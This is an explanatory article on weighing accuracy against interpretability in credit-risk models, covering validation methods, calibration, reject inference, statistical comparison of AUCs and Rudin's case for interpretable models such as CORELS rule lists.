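# When to Deploy a Predictive Model That Is More Accurate but Cannot Be Explained

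## Opaque models and what held-out validation shows

A predictive model is a formula or program that takes recorded facts about a case and returns an estimate, usually a probability, of something not yet known. Banks use them to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, insurers to estimate what a driver will cost in claims, and hospitals to estimate which patients will get worse. Consumer lenders have long used scorecards, which add up points for each characteristic of the applicant, so a loan officer can check a score by hand.

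Newer methods often predict default somewhat better than a scorecard, but nobody can follow how they arrive at a given prediction. Suppose a lender builds one model of each kind and tests both on 20,000 old loans that it didn't use to build either. If the newer model does better, the lender knows that it is more accurate on those loans, but not why. Whether to deploy it depends on how much the missing explanation matters and how much the lender can conclude from the test result without one.

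### Two kinds of opacity

An opaque model, or black box, is a predictor whose workings no person can follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says a model can be opaque because its function is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Even a simple model can be opaque if its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes in more than 130 factors, and its vendor does not publish the formula. Rudin judges from its documentation that COMPAS would count as an interpretable model if the vendor released it.

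Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. A model's owner can end secrecy by publishing the formula, or a buyer can demand its disclosure in the contract. But publication does little to help readers understand a formula made of thousands of branching rules.

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, has had both problems at once. It says it uses logistic regression, the usual basis of a scorecard, and gradient tree boosting, which is far harder to follow. It disclosed the procedures to the data protection authority, but critics long called the scores opaque, as Logan reports in *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026*. In March 2026 the bureau introduced a new score with twelve criteria and a scale of 100 to 999 points, and it published the formula so that people can work out their own score. To make this possible, it also had to cut the number of criteria, which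 Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, puts at around 100 before the change.

The older kind of score is still in use. SCHUFA said that about 25 percent of its industry-score customers used the new score, and it expected half of all customers to use it by the end of 2026. Hesse reports that in September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found other models in use alongside the published one, some of them more complex, including a separate score for mortgages. Even a German applicant who fully understands the published formula may therefore face a decision based on a different one.

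An interpretable model has a restricted form, chosen so that people can follow how it reaches each prediction. A post-hoc explanation uses a second method, run afterwards, to account for an opaque model's output. With a credit scorecard, "40 points lost for a missed payment" is part of the calculation that led to the refusal. As a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model, the same statement is an estimate of how the model works, and it can be wrong even when the model's prediction is correct. Rudin gives the example of a linear model that the news organisation ProPublica fitted to COMPAS scores. That model depended on race, but COMPAS itself may use only age and criminal history, which correlate with race.

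### From an applicant's data to a probability

Four types of model come up repeatedly in credit. Each takes a row of facts about the applicant and outputs a probability of default.

A scorecard usually comes from logistic regression, which multiplies each fact x by a fixed weight b and adds the results: z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then turns the total into a probability. If an applicant's total is −3, the probability of default is 4.7 percent. If a recent missed payment adds 1 to the total, the probability rises to 11.9 percent. The scorecard's points are these terms, rescaled and rounded, with the sign reversed so that a high score means low risk. According to PwC Legal, the new SCHUFA score gives 264 of a maximum 999 points for having no payment disruptions.

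A generalized additive model keeps the sum but replaces each fixed weight with a curve: z = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … The curve for credit card use might stay flat until a borrower has used half the credit limit and climb steeply near the limit, which a single weight cannot express. Each input's whole contribution to z is the height of its curve at the applicant's value. A lender can plot every curve and see whether any bends the wrong way.

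Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of small decision trees. Every applicant's total starts at the same average value. The first tree sorts applicants by a few yes-or-no questions (income below some amount, a missed payment in the past year) and moves each group's total a little up or down. Each later tree is fitted to the errors that remain, often for hundreds of trees. The same formula as before then converts the total into a probability. Anyone can read a single tree, but the sum is hard to interpret. Income may appear in dozens of trees, each time in combination with other facts, so its effect on one applicant depends on nearly all of that applicant's other data.

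A tabular foundation model makes predictions without being fitted to the lender's data. *TabPFN-3* (Prior Labs Team, 2026) describes a neural network trained beforehand only on artificially generated tables. The lender inputs a table of past borrowers with their known outcomes, along with the applicant's row. The network compares the applicant with every past borrower and gives each borrower a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. In outline, the prediction is the weighted average of the outcomes, so if past defaulters hold 12 percent of the weight, the estimated probability of default is 12 percent.

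That last step is simple arithmetic. The opacity comes from the comparison before it, which uses 53 million learned parameters. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) call such architectures "fundamentally opaque" and propose a version that exposes the final weights. It performed on par with existing tabular foundation models on 55 benchmark datasets. A lender using it could see which past borrowers counted most towards a prediction, but not why the network treated them as similar to the applicant.

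### Testing on held-out cases

A flexible model can fit the cases used to build it almost perfectly and still predict new cases badly, because it has reproduced accidents of the original cases. Held-out validation detects this by measuring accuracy on cases that were not used to build the model. The simplest form is a random split, in which the lender sets aside perhaps a third of its past loans at random, builds the model on the rest, and compares the predictions for the set-aside loans with what happened to them.

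Cross-validation uses every loan once for testing. The lender divides the loans into, say, five groups, builds the model on four, tests it on the fifth, repeats this until each group has been the test group, and averages the five results. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) cross-validated 33 methods on 14 loan datasets in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*. They tuned any settings on a separate part of the building data, never on the test group, and computed the values for filling in missing numbers from the building data alone. These precautions are easy to get wrong in practice, and without them information about the test loans leaks into the model and the score comes out too high.

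Random splits and ordinary cross-validation mix the years, so a model may be trained on loans made in 2024 and tested on loans made in 2022, which no lender can do in practice. An out-of-time test uses only later cases, for instance by building the model on loans from 2021 to 2023 and testing it on loans from 2024. This test is usually harder and closer to how a lender would use the model. Baesens and colleagues say future benchmarks should include such temporal holdouts, though their own results come from cross-validation.

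### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure in credit is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the chance that a model ranks a random bad case as riskier than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose models A and B score the same five invented borrowers, and B's predictions are half of A's. Both models have the same AUC because halving every prediction preserves the ranking.

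| Borrower | Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defaulted | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | repaid | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | defaulted | 35% | 17.5% |
| 4 | repaid | 25% | 12.5% |
| 5 | repaid | 10% | 5% |

Pairing each of the two defaulters with each of the three repayers gives six pairs. Model A ranks the defaulter higher in five of them. The exception is borrower 3, who defaulted but ranks below borrower 2, who repaid. Model A's AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Lenders often quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is twice the AUC minus one. Model B puts the borrowers in the same order, so its AUC is also 0.83.

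Yet the two models make very different forecasts. Two of the five borrowers, or 40 percent, defaulted. Model A's predictions average 40 percent and model B's average 20 percent. Model B lacks calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and the rates at which events occur. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 applicants a 5 percent chance of default, about 50 of them should default. A matching overall average is only a weak check of calibration, since a model can overstate the risk of one group, understate that of another, and still get the total right.

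The Brier score is the average squared gap between each predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), so lower is better. Model A scores 0.157 and model B 0.224. As Baesens and colleagues point out, the score combines calibration, or how closely the probabilities match actual default rates, with how well the probabilities separate good cases from bad. In a portfolio where 22 percent default, a model that gives everyone a 22 percent probability has the right average but an AUC of 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.172, which is better than model B's even though the model is useless for choosing among applicants.

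On real credit data, models often rank borrowers well but estimate their probabilities of default poorly. In the benchmark by Baesens and colleagues, the tabular foundation model TabICL ranked borrowers clearly better than logistic regression, with an average AUC of 0.753 against 0.715, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.157 against 0.144. TabPFN-3 had the best AUC (0.764) and Brier score (0.125) of all 33 methods, yet it predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets. The shortfall averaged 1.42 percentage points, or 142 unpredicted defaults in a book of 10,000 loans.

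Logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points on average. The standard way of fitting it makes a small average error likely, because it forces the average prediction to equal the default rate in the data used to build the model. TabPFN-3 has no such constraint. Its probabilities are trustworthy to the extent that the lender's portfolio resembles the artificial tables it was trained on. Baesens and colleagues leave open whether the shortfall comes from a mismatch between the portfolio and those tables or from some other part of the system.

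How much miscalibration matters depends on how the lender uses the model. A lender that accepts the safest 60 percent of applicants only needs the model to rank them correctly, but one that uses the probabilities to set interest rates, loan-loss provisions or capital needs them to be accurate. The lender can often correct them by recalibration, which maps the model's outputs to observed default rates and leaves the ranking mostly unchanged. This works on an opaque model as well as on a scorecard, since it uses only predictions and outcomes. But it needs enough recorded defaults to fit the mapping, and Baesens and colleagues count its reliability with few defaults, and over time, among the unsettled questions.

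### What a good score licenses

A held-out score estimates a model's accuracy on new cases drawn the same way as the test cases. For a lending model, that means the same sort of applicants, the same definition of default, the same forms and data feeds, and the same policy for deciding who gets a loan. Because a bank's records show repayment only for the people it accepted, a test on those records doesn't directly measure accuracy on the people it used to turn away. This gap matters if the new model is meant to approve some of them.

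Within those limits, held-out validation estimates accuracy as well for an opaque model as for a scorecard, because it compares predictions with outcomes and doesn't require anyone to look inside the model. This is the strongest part of the case for deploying a model that no one can explain.

A random split cannot show whether future cases will resemble past ones. An out-of-time test gives some evidence, but only about the period it covers. Lenders change their products, economic conditions change, and the data a model receives in use drift away from the data used to evaluate it, a difference known as distribution shift. Scorecards have the same problem, but a person can read through the list of points and consider which ones a recession would make unreliable.

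The model may also rely on something it should not. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on some of the images and indicated the type of X-ray machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs. Where sicker patients are more often X-rayed with the portable machine, this shortcut raises accuracy, even on held-out images, because they carry the same word. Part of a higher held-out score then comes from the shortcut, and that part can disappear at a hospital with different equipment.

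A held-out AUC also doesn't give a lender reasons to put in a refusal letter, which the law requires in the United States, among other places. AUC measures how well the model ranks thousands of applicants, not why it gave one applicant a low score. A lender using a scorecard can list the items that lowered the applicant's score most, but a lender using an opaque model has to run a post-hoc method to produce reasons. The held-out test checks only the model's predictions, so those reasons can be wrong for every refusal even when the AUC is 0.9.

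## Measuring how much accuracy the opaque model adds

Suppose a lender tests its scorecard and a new gradient boosting model on the same 20,000 past loans, of which 1,000 defaulted. The scorecard has an AUC of 0.740 and the boosting model 0.755. This means that in 1,000 random pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, the boosting model would rank the defaulter as riskier in about 15 more pairs than the scorecard would.

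The boosting model's flexibility may account for that gain, and flexibility is what the lender would be trading explanations for. But newer data, more careful building, an easy test period or luck could produce the same 0.015. A fair comparison rules these out in order:

1. Build both models on the same loans, with the same inputs to choose from.
2. Put similar effort into tuning each one.
3. Test both on loans made later than any used to build them.
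4. Put a confidence interval on the difference in AUC.
5. Check the calibration of both, and recalibrate if necessary.
6. Convert the difference into approvals, defaults and money.

### Same inputs, same effort

Lenders usually compare a new model with the scorecard they already use, which may be years old and draw on fewer sources of data. The fair comparison is with a scorecard rebuilt on the new model's data.

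Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, separated the effect of the method from that of the data. Their study was for FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research centre, with support from JPMorgan Chase and Capital One. The data covered 424,546 people who opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019, and combined credit bureau records with bank account histories. For each set of inputs, they built one model with logistic regression and one with XGBoost, a gradient boosting program. They counted an account as a default if it went 90 days overdue, or worse, within 12 months.

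With bureau data alone, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.865 and XGBoost 0.883. Adding bank account data raised each AUC by less than 0.003. In this case, nearly all of the gain came from switching from logistic regression to XGBoost.

The result was different when a traditional credit score, which condenses the detailed bureau records into one number, replaced those records. The score alone had an AUC of 0.866, and XGBoost with the score and the bank data reached 0.872. A logistic regression on the same inputs reached 0.870, so about two-thirds of the 0.006 gain came from adding the bank data and the rest from using XGBoost. XGBoost does well by finding combinations among many inputs, and there are few to find when a single score replaces the bureau records.

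Two methods given the same inputs may use different numbers of them. Zhao and Cochran derived 1,976 measures from the bank accounts, and their regressions typically kept 10 to 20. They let XGBoost use almost all the measures, and found that removing its weakest inputs generally made it worse. They note that banks often limit the number of inputs more strictly, so a bank might see a smaller gain.

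Tuning means trying different settings, such as the number and depth of the trees, and keeping those that predict best on data set aside for the purpose. Zhao and Cochran ran 300 trials for each XGBoost model. They also worked on the regressions. For the bureau data, they built separate scorecards for five groups of borrowers, such as people with a past bankruptcy, and transformed inputs by hand where risk didn't rise in a straight line. If a regression hasn't had this kind of work, the gap between it and the opaque model is a poor measure of how much accuracy opacity adds.

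### The gap across 14 loan datasets

In their benchmark, Baesens and colleagues gave 20 tuning trials to each method that had settings to tune, and ran the tabular foundation models as supplied. Mean AUC was 0.764 for TabPFN-3, 0.750 for CatBoost (the best of the gradient boosting programs) and 0.715 for logistic regression. TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on every dataset and CatBoost on all but one.

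The gain over logistic regression depends on which opaque model the lender picks. It is 0.050 for TabPFN-3, 0.035 for CatBoost and 0.011 for XGBoost, which averaged 0.725. Twenty trials may have been too few for XGBoost, but the benchmark results aren't enough to tell. A lender that installs XGBoost because it read that machine learning adds 0.05 may therefore get a smaller gain than it expected.

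Baesens and colleagues also tested the methods on scarce data. They cut nine large datasets to as few as 100 loans, and in a second experiment removed defaults from six datasets until only 0.25 percent of loans were defaults. They ran all methods with preset settings.

| Test | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 loans | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15% of loans default | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
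| 0.25% of loans default | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost shrank from 0.023 with 750 loans to 0.009 with 30,000. The lead grew from about 0.012 to 0.035 as defaults became rarer. This makes sense because TabPFN-3 has already learned patterns from other tables, and those patterns help most when the lender's own data contain little information.

CatBoost has no such help, and it barely beat logistic regression with 750 loans and lost to it when defaults were rarest. A lender launching a new product could therefore gain from a foundation model but not from boosting. The evidence is indirect, though, because the small samples were made by removing loans from large portfolios, and a loan book that is naturally small or safe may differ in other ways. The full datasets are also riskier than many lenders' books, with default rates from 6.7 to 40 percent, compared with about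 2.3 percent in Zhao and Cochran's data.

The 33 methods include logistic regression, older methods such as naive Bayes, tree ensembles and neural networks, but no generalized additive model. So the 0.050 is the gap between the best opaque model and a model that gives each input a fixed weight. The best interpretable model could use curves and might recover much of that difference. Baesens and colleagues cite research in which interpretable methods lost little accuracy. Zhao and Cochran didn't test an additive model either, so the same caution applies to their 0.018.

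### Testing on later loans

Neither study shows whether the gain lasts over time. The benchmark used cross-validation, not an out-of-time test. Zhao and Cochran held back loans from July 2018, November 2018 and March 2019 and built their models on loans from the surrounding months. They call this a "stratified" out-of-time sample and acknowledge that it comes from nearly the same period as the building data and tends to give higher scores. They had no stable later period because the pandemic had disrupted repayment on later loans.

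In *How Magic a Bullet Is Machine Learning for Credit Analysis?*, Wang and Perkins (2025) used data from LendingClub, the largest online lender of personal loans in the period they studied, and tested on later loans. They found that machine learning improved predictions of default, though the improvement was larger within a year than further ahead.

In the 2019 working-paper version, Wang and Perkins built models on three-year loans made in a given month, then tested them on other loans from that month and on loans made 12 and about 36 months later. The longest gap is the realistic one for a lender that waits for complete outcomes. Such a lender won't know how all its January 2012 loans turned out until early 2015, so it can only use a model trained on them to score people who apply at least three years later.

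Boosted trees had the highest AUC at all three distances, but their lead over logistic regression was larger on same-month loans than on later ones. According to the Boston Fed's summary of the study, logistic regression even predicts better than the machine learning models at a far enough horizon. More data didn't reliably increase the advantage of machine learning either. In many periods that advantage peaked at one or a few thousand loans and then declined. Wang and Perkins think the likely reason is drift, because a model that fits the old loans more closely has learned more that no longer holds when the relationship between borrowers' characteristics and default changes.

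Their choice of baseline matters too. From 2012 on, LASSO, a penalised regression that drops weak inputs, came close to the tree models on same-month and near-future loans. On the Brier score it was roughly level with them, and all of them beat plain logistic regression. Some of the apparent benefit of complex models was therefore available from a better-built simple one. (Before 2012 LendingClub made so few loans a month that LASSO often did no better than guessing.)

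The study's main models used the local unemployment rate from after each loan was made, which no lender knows when it decides on an application. All the models had this advantage, so the comparison between them is still informative, but a lender would not get the same AUC figures in practice.

The hypothetical lender should repeat the test with a longer gap. If the 0.015 came from a random split, it is probably too high. The lender could shorten the wait by predicting default within 12 months, as Zhao and Cochran did, but this would ignore borrowers who default later.

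### The applicants nobody lent to

All 20,000 test loans went to people the lender had accepted. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) warn in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that testing on accepted borrowers overstates how well a model will do on all applicants, because an earlier model has already picked out the safest.

The measured difference in accuracy between two models can also be too large or too small. Suppose the old scorecard refused everyone below 500 points. Many of those people would have defaulted, but they aren't in the test, so the scorecard's success in screening them out isn't counted. The test includes only people the scorecard approved, and it is less able to distinguish among them. A new model that uses other information doesn't have this disadvantage, so its advantage may look too big.

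The new model's mistakes below 500 points are also missing. Its training data included nobody in that range, and decision trees predict the same average there as at the edge of the data.

The problem is harder to correct when the reasons for refusal aren't recorded. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of applicants with a County Court Judgment, a British court order to pay a debt, whom a lender may refuse by hand even if the scorecard would accept them. If the model's inputs don't include such judgments, an accepted and a refused applicant can look identical in the data but carry different risks, so giving more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones won't fix the problem.

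The cleanest remedy is to approve a random sample of applicants, including some the lender would normally refuse, and see who repays. Lenders rarely do this because it means making loans they expect to lose money on. Kozodoi and colleagues used such a sample from a microlender to check two cheaper remedies.

One method is reject inference, which guesses the outcomes of refused applicants and adds them to the data used to build the model. They found that it had only modest potential to improve a scorecard. The other method changes how the model is tested. It starts from a prior estimate of how likely each refused applicant was to default, draws outcomes at random from those probabilities, computes the model's accuracy on accepted and refused applicants together, and averages the results over many draws. Using this method to decide what share of applicants to accept raised profit by about 8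 percent in their experiments. Its weakness is that the lender must supply the prior estimate, which often comes from the old scorecard.

Zhao and Cochran could partly get around the problem because their data came from many lenders. The data include people who were refused by one bank but accepted by another, though not people whom every lender refused.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

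A different sample of 20,000 loans would have given a different result. For a sample with 1,000 defaults, a standard formula gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.009, so the 95 percent interval is roughly 0.722 to 0.758 for the scorecard and 0.737 to 0.773 for the boosting model. The overlap between these intervals does not show that the models are equally good.

That conclusion ignores the fact that both models scored the same loans. If the sample happens to contain defaulters who were easy to spot, both AUCs rise together and the difference barely moves. The standard error of the difference takes this into account:

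SE = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the two AUC estimates. With r = 0.9, the result is 0.0041. The 95 percent interval on the gain is 0.015 ± 1.96 × 0.0041, or about 0.007 to 0.023, so the boosting model probably ranks such borrowers better. If the lender had tested each model on a separate sample of the same size, the interval would have run from −0.010 to 0.040.

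Now suppose the lender has only 2,000 test loans with 100 defaults. Even when both models score the same loans, the interval is again about −0.010 to 0.040. It includes zero, so the lender can't rule out that the scorecard is as good or better. Collecting more repaid loans would hardly help, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of defaults.

In practice r is unknown, so lenders can use the bootstrap instead. They redraw the test loans at random, allowing repeats, compute both AUCs each time, and see how much the difference varies. Zhao and Cochran did this with 100 redraws and found the gains from machine learning statistically significant. But these methods only measure the uncertainty due to which loans happened to be in the test set. An interval of 0.007 to 0.023 doesn't account for drift or missing applicants.

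A real gain can also be too small to matter. Baesens and colleagues treated any AUC difference under 0.01 as negligible. With that threshold, they estimated a 0.87 probability that TabPFN-3 is better than logistic regression, but only a 0.57 probability that it is better than CatBoost and a 0.43 probability that the two are equivalent. The invented lender's interval includes values above and below 0.01. Whether 0.01 is the right threshold depends on how many loans the lender makes and what a default costs.

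### From AUC to approvals and losses

Calibration has to come before this conversion. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose predicted probability of default is below 5 percent. It will then approve more people using a model that understates risk than using one that doesn't, even if the first model ranks them no better. TabPFN-3 would have this effect because it predicted too few defaults. CatBoost overestimated the default rate in the benchmark by an average of 1.27 percentage points. The lender should recalibrate both models or compare them at the same number of approvals.

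Zhao and Cochran first calibrated their models to one another and then simulated lenders with three different limits on predicted risk. These are the results for the models built on bureau data, weighted to resemble people opening new credit accounts across the United States:

| Highest risk accepted | Approved, logistic regression | Approved, XGBoost | Share of defaulters approved, logistic regression | Share of defaulters approved, XGBoost |
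|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 65.2% | 67.7% | 12.4% | 11.2% |
| 5% | 74.9% | 76.0% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| 7% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 31.8% | 27.2% |

FinRegLab's short summary of the study reports up to 2 percent more accuracy and as much as 4 percent more approvals. Both are relative increases. AUC rises from 0.865 to 0.883, and approvals rise from 65.2 to 67.7 percent, or 2.5 percentage points. The extra approvals go mainly to the cautious lender. At the 7 percent limit, typical of subprime lending, approvals hardly change, and the lender benefits by approving fewer borrowers who go on to default.

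These figures are probably optimistic for any particular lender. Zhao and Cochran calibrated the models with defaults from the test sample, which a lender can't do before making the loans. Their sample leans towards people with good credit and higher incomes, and includes few with little or no credit history. The simulation assumes that every repaid loan earns the same amount and every default costs the same amount. As they point out, a card issuer that profits from customers who carry a balance might do better with a model that is more accurate for near-prime borrowers, even if its overall AUC is lower.

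The invented lender can convert its own accuracy gain into money. It makes 60,000 loans a year and plans to keep making that many, lending to the safest four-fifths of applicants like those in its test. Of the 16,000 test loans the scorecard ranks safest, 480 (3.0 percent) defaulted, compared with 448 (2.8 percent) of the 16,000 the boosting model ranks safest. At those rates, 60,000 loans would produce 1,800 defaults a year with the scorecard and 1,680 with the boosting model. If each default costs $6,000, the boosting model would save the lender 120 × $6,000 = $720,000 a year.

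The estimate of $720,000 a year rests on a difference of 32 loans in the test. If the saving is proportional to the AUC gain, the interval of 0.007 to 0.023 corresponds to roughly $340,000 to $1.1 million a year. The lender still has to subtract the cost of checking, monitoring and explaining the opaque model. The $720,000 is also the saving compared with the lender's scorecard. If an interpretable model closed half the gap in defaults, the opaque model would save only $360,000 a year more than the interpretable one.

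## Looking for an interpretable model that does as well

So far the invented lender has compared its boosting model only with a scorecard. An additive model, a short list of rules or a better scorecard might recover some or all of the 0.015 in AUC, which would give the lender an explanation with little or no loss of accuracy. Rudin argues that an interpretable model that does as well often exists for the kind of data that lenders, courts and hospitals hold, and that many researchers never look for one because they assume it can't exist.

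### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin's claim is about structured data, which means tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as income or the number of missed payments. She says that on such data, boosted trees, random forests and neural networks often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules, provided the analyst has prepared the inputs well. She accepts that there can be a gap in accuracy, but calls the belief that there must be one a myth.

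She also thinks published comparisons make the gap look bigger than it is. Reviewers often reject papers that report small gains, so researchers have a reason to tune their own method carefully and the baseline carelessly. In her experience, changing the settings of one algorithm can matter more than switching to another.

Rudin argues that interpretability can even raise accuracy, because people who can follow a model notice what is wrong with the data. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from free-text repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. With the dataset held fixed, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. Reading the models, correcting the data and refitting brought much larger improvements, and the most accurate models in the end were sparse, meaning that they used few inputs. A benchmark in which every method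 uses the same finished table can't measure this effect. But an analyst could also use an interpretable model to clean the data and then fit a boosting model to the cleaned table, so better data alone are not a reason to deploy the interpretable one.

A model with many inputs also gives people more chances to enter something wrong. Rudin supposes that staff filling in the questionnaire for COMPAS, the court risk score, get each of its 130-odd factors wrong 1 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73 percent. With three inputs it is 3 percent. These figures exaggerate the difference in harm, because one wrong answer in 130 may barely change a score, while a wrong count of past offences can reverse a three-rule prediction. The argument is also weaker for a lender that receives its data electronically from a credit bureau, though bureau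 files contain errors too.

Her last point is about facts the model isn't given. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to consider themselves. A judge who can't see the formula may not know this is missing, and may count it twice or not at all. The final decision can then be less accurate than the score.

### A three-rule model beside COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example is a model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), which she helped develop, produced it from records in Broward County, Florida. This is the whole model:

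1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions, both for people who were arrested again and for people who weren't. They have little else in common:

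| | COMPAS | CORELS rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More than 130 factors | Age, prior offences and, optionally, sex |
| Origin | Experts designed it around surveys | An algorithm found it in past cases |
| Formula | Secret | Published |
| Price | Paid software licence | Free |

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

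The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Suppose a three-rule list misclassifies 34 percent of cases and a four-rule list misclassifies 33.5 percent. Adding the penalties to the errors gives 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.370 and 0.335 + 0.04 = 0.375, so CORELS keeps the shorter list.

Checking every possible rule list would take impossibly long, even for a small dataset. CORELS uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists at once, and it solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. Its answer is provably the best rule list for that objective on the training data, so if the list predicts badly, the analyst knows that the search didn't fail. Older tree-building methods choose one split at a time and may miss better combinations. When such a tree predicts badly, the analyst can't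 tell whether the search failed or trees are too simple for the problem.

The comparison is strong evidence that courts gain little accuracy by paying for a secret score. It is much weaker evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy, because COMPAS is opaque only because it is secret and isn't a modern machine learning model. Other studies Rudin cites are more relevant to a lender. In them, standard machine learning and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well across many definitions of reoffending and types of crime. A lender would also need more than a yes-or-no prediction, because it uses probabilities to set prices and provisions.

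### Two proposed mandates

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. The seller of a black box would have to show that no such model exists, and selling a black box when one does could count as false advertising. She thinks a rule is necessary because the market favors black boxes. A company that charges for each prediction can't easily charge for a three-rule model that anyone can copy. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She concedes that a mandate applied too broadly could drive companies out of areas where machine learning would help.

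It is hard to define "equally well". Suppose the invented lender builds an additive model with an AUC of 0.751, against 0.755 for boosting. With the same standard error as before, the 95 percent interval on the remaining gap of 0.004 runs from about −0.004 to 0.012. The additive model could be slightly better, or worse by more than the 0.01 that Baesens and colleagues treat as negligible. If the rule counted two models as equal whenever the difference wasn't statistically significant, almost any two models would count as equal in a small test. A workable rule would have to specify a margin and how much data the test needs.

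Rudin's weaker proposal avoids this problem by requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The invented lender would report 0.740 for the scorecard, 0.751 for the additive model and 0.755 for boosting, and others could judge whether boosting's extra 0.004 justified its opacity. A lender that wanted the opaque model could still build its interpretable models carelessly. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this, but critics would need access to the data to show that a better interpretable model was possible.

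### Why a match might exist

Rudin explains why simple models often do so well without assuming that the world is simple. She starts from the fact that a finite dataset rarely singles out one best model. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make the idea precise. Take a class of models F, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let L(f) be the average error of model f on the training data, and let f* be the model with the lowest error. The Rashomon set is every model within a margin θ of the best:

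{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class. For example, a lender might consider 10,000 possible trees, the best of which misclassifies 20 percent of loans. With a margin of one percentage point, the set contains every tree that misclassifies 21 percent or less. If there are 400 such trees, the ratio is 4 percent.

Rudin argues that if the Rashomon set is large and its members differ from one another, some of them probably lie close to a simpler function. That function would be nearly as accurate, so it would also belong to the set. She presents this as a conjecture, writing that she "suspects" large sets are common in practice and that they "probably" contain simple models.

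Semenova and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how closely a simple class of models can approximate a richer one, some simple model is about as accurate as the best model in the richer class. That simple model can also be expected to perform similarly on new cases. A particular loan book may not meet those assumptions, and they acknowledge that it is hard in general to prove that a given Rashomon set, the set of models with close to the best accuracy, contains an interpretable model.

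Their other evidence comes from 52 public datasets, on which they fitted increasingly complex classes of models, such as deeper and deeper trees. At first the error of the best model fell while the Rashomon ratio stayed about the same or grew. Past a certain point the error stopped falling and the ratio shrank, so extra complexity added many bad models and hardly any better ones. All 52 datasets showed this pattern. The turning point was often a good choice of complexity.

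Noise in the outcomes may explain why large Rashomon sets are common. Two borrowers can have identical records, yet one defaults because of a divorce that no input could have predicted. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Chen, Parr and Rudin argue that noise makes flexible models do worse on held-out cases, which leads the analyst to choose a simpler class, where good models make up a larger share of the total. They prove some of these links, for example when outcomes flip at random, but the analyst's move to a simpler class is an observation about how people work. Noise also doesn't guarantee that the simplest models will match more complex ones. Loan default is noisy, yet TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 loan datasets in the benchmark by Baesens and colleagues.

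Measuring a Rashomon set directly is difficult, so Semenova and colleagues suggest an easier, indirect check: run several very different standard algorithms and compare their held-out scores. If the scores are similar, the set may be large, and a more thorough search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed. If logistic regression is among the methods with similar scores, the lender already has an interpretable model that does as well. The check is more useful when a random forest, a boosting model and a neural network score alike but logistic regression scores worse, since an interpretable model with curves or a few combinations of inputs might then match them.

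### How to search

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models and small trees, moving on to additive models, and measuring the gain at each step.

The easiest option is a better scorecard. Analysts usually fit a logistic regression and round its weights into points, which can lose accuracy. RiskSLIM, an algorithm Rudin helped develop, searches directly for whole-number points between −10 and 10 and penalizes each input it uses. It takes a few minutes with a moderate number of inputs. One of her collaborators had spent months trying to do this by hand, adding and removing inputs and rounding the results.

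Small optimal trees and rule lists are another option. Rudin says older methods may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. She also describes rule sets that refuse an applicant if any one of several conditions is met, such as "a recent missed payment and a high share of overdue accounts". The full set may have hundreds of conditions, but a refused applicant needs to see only one that applied.

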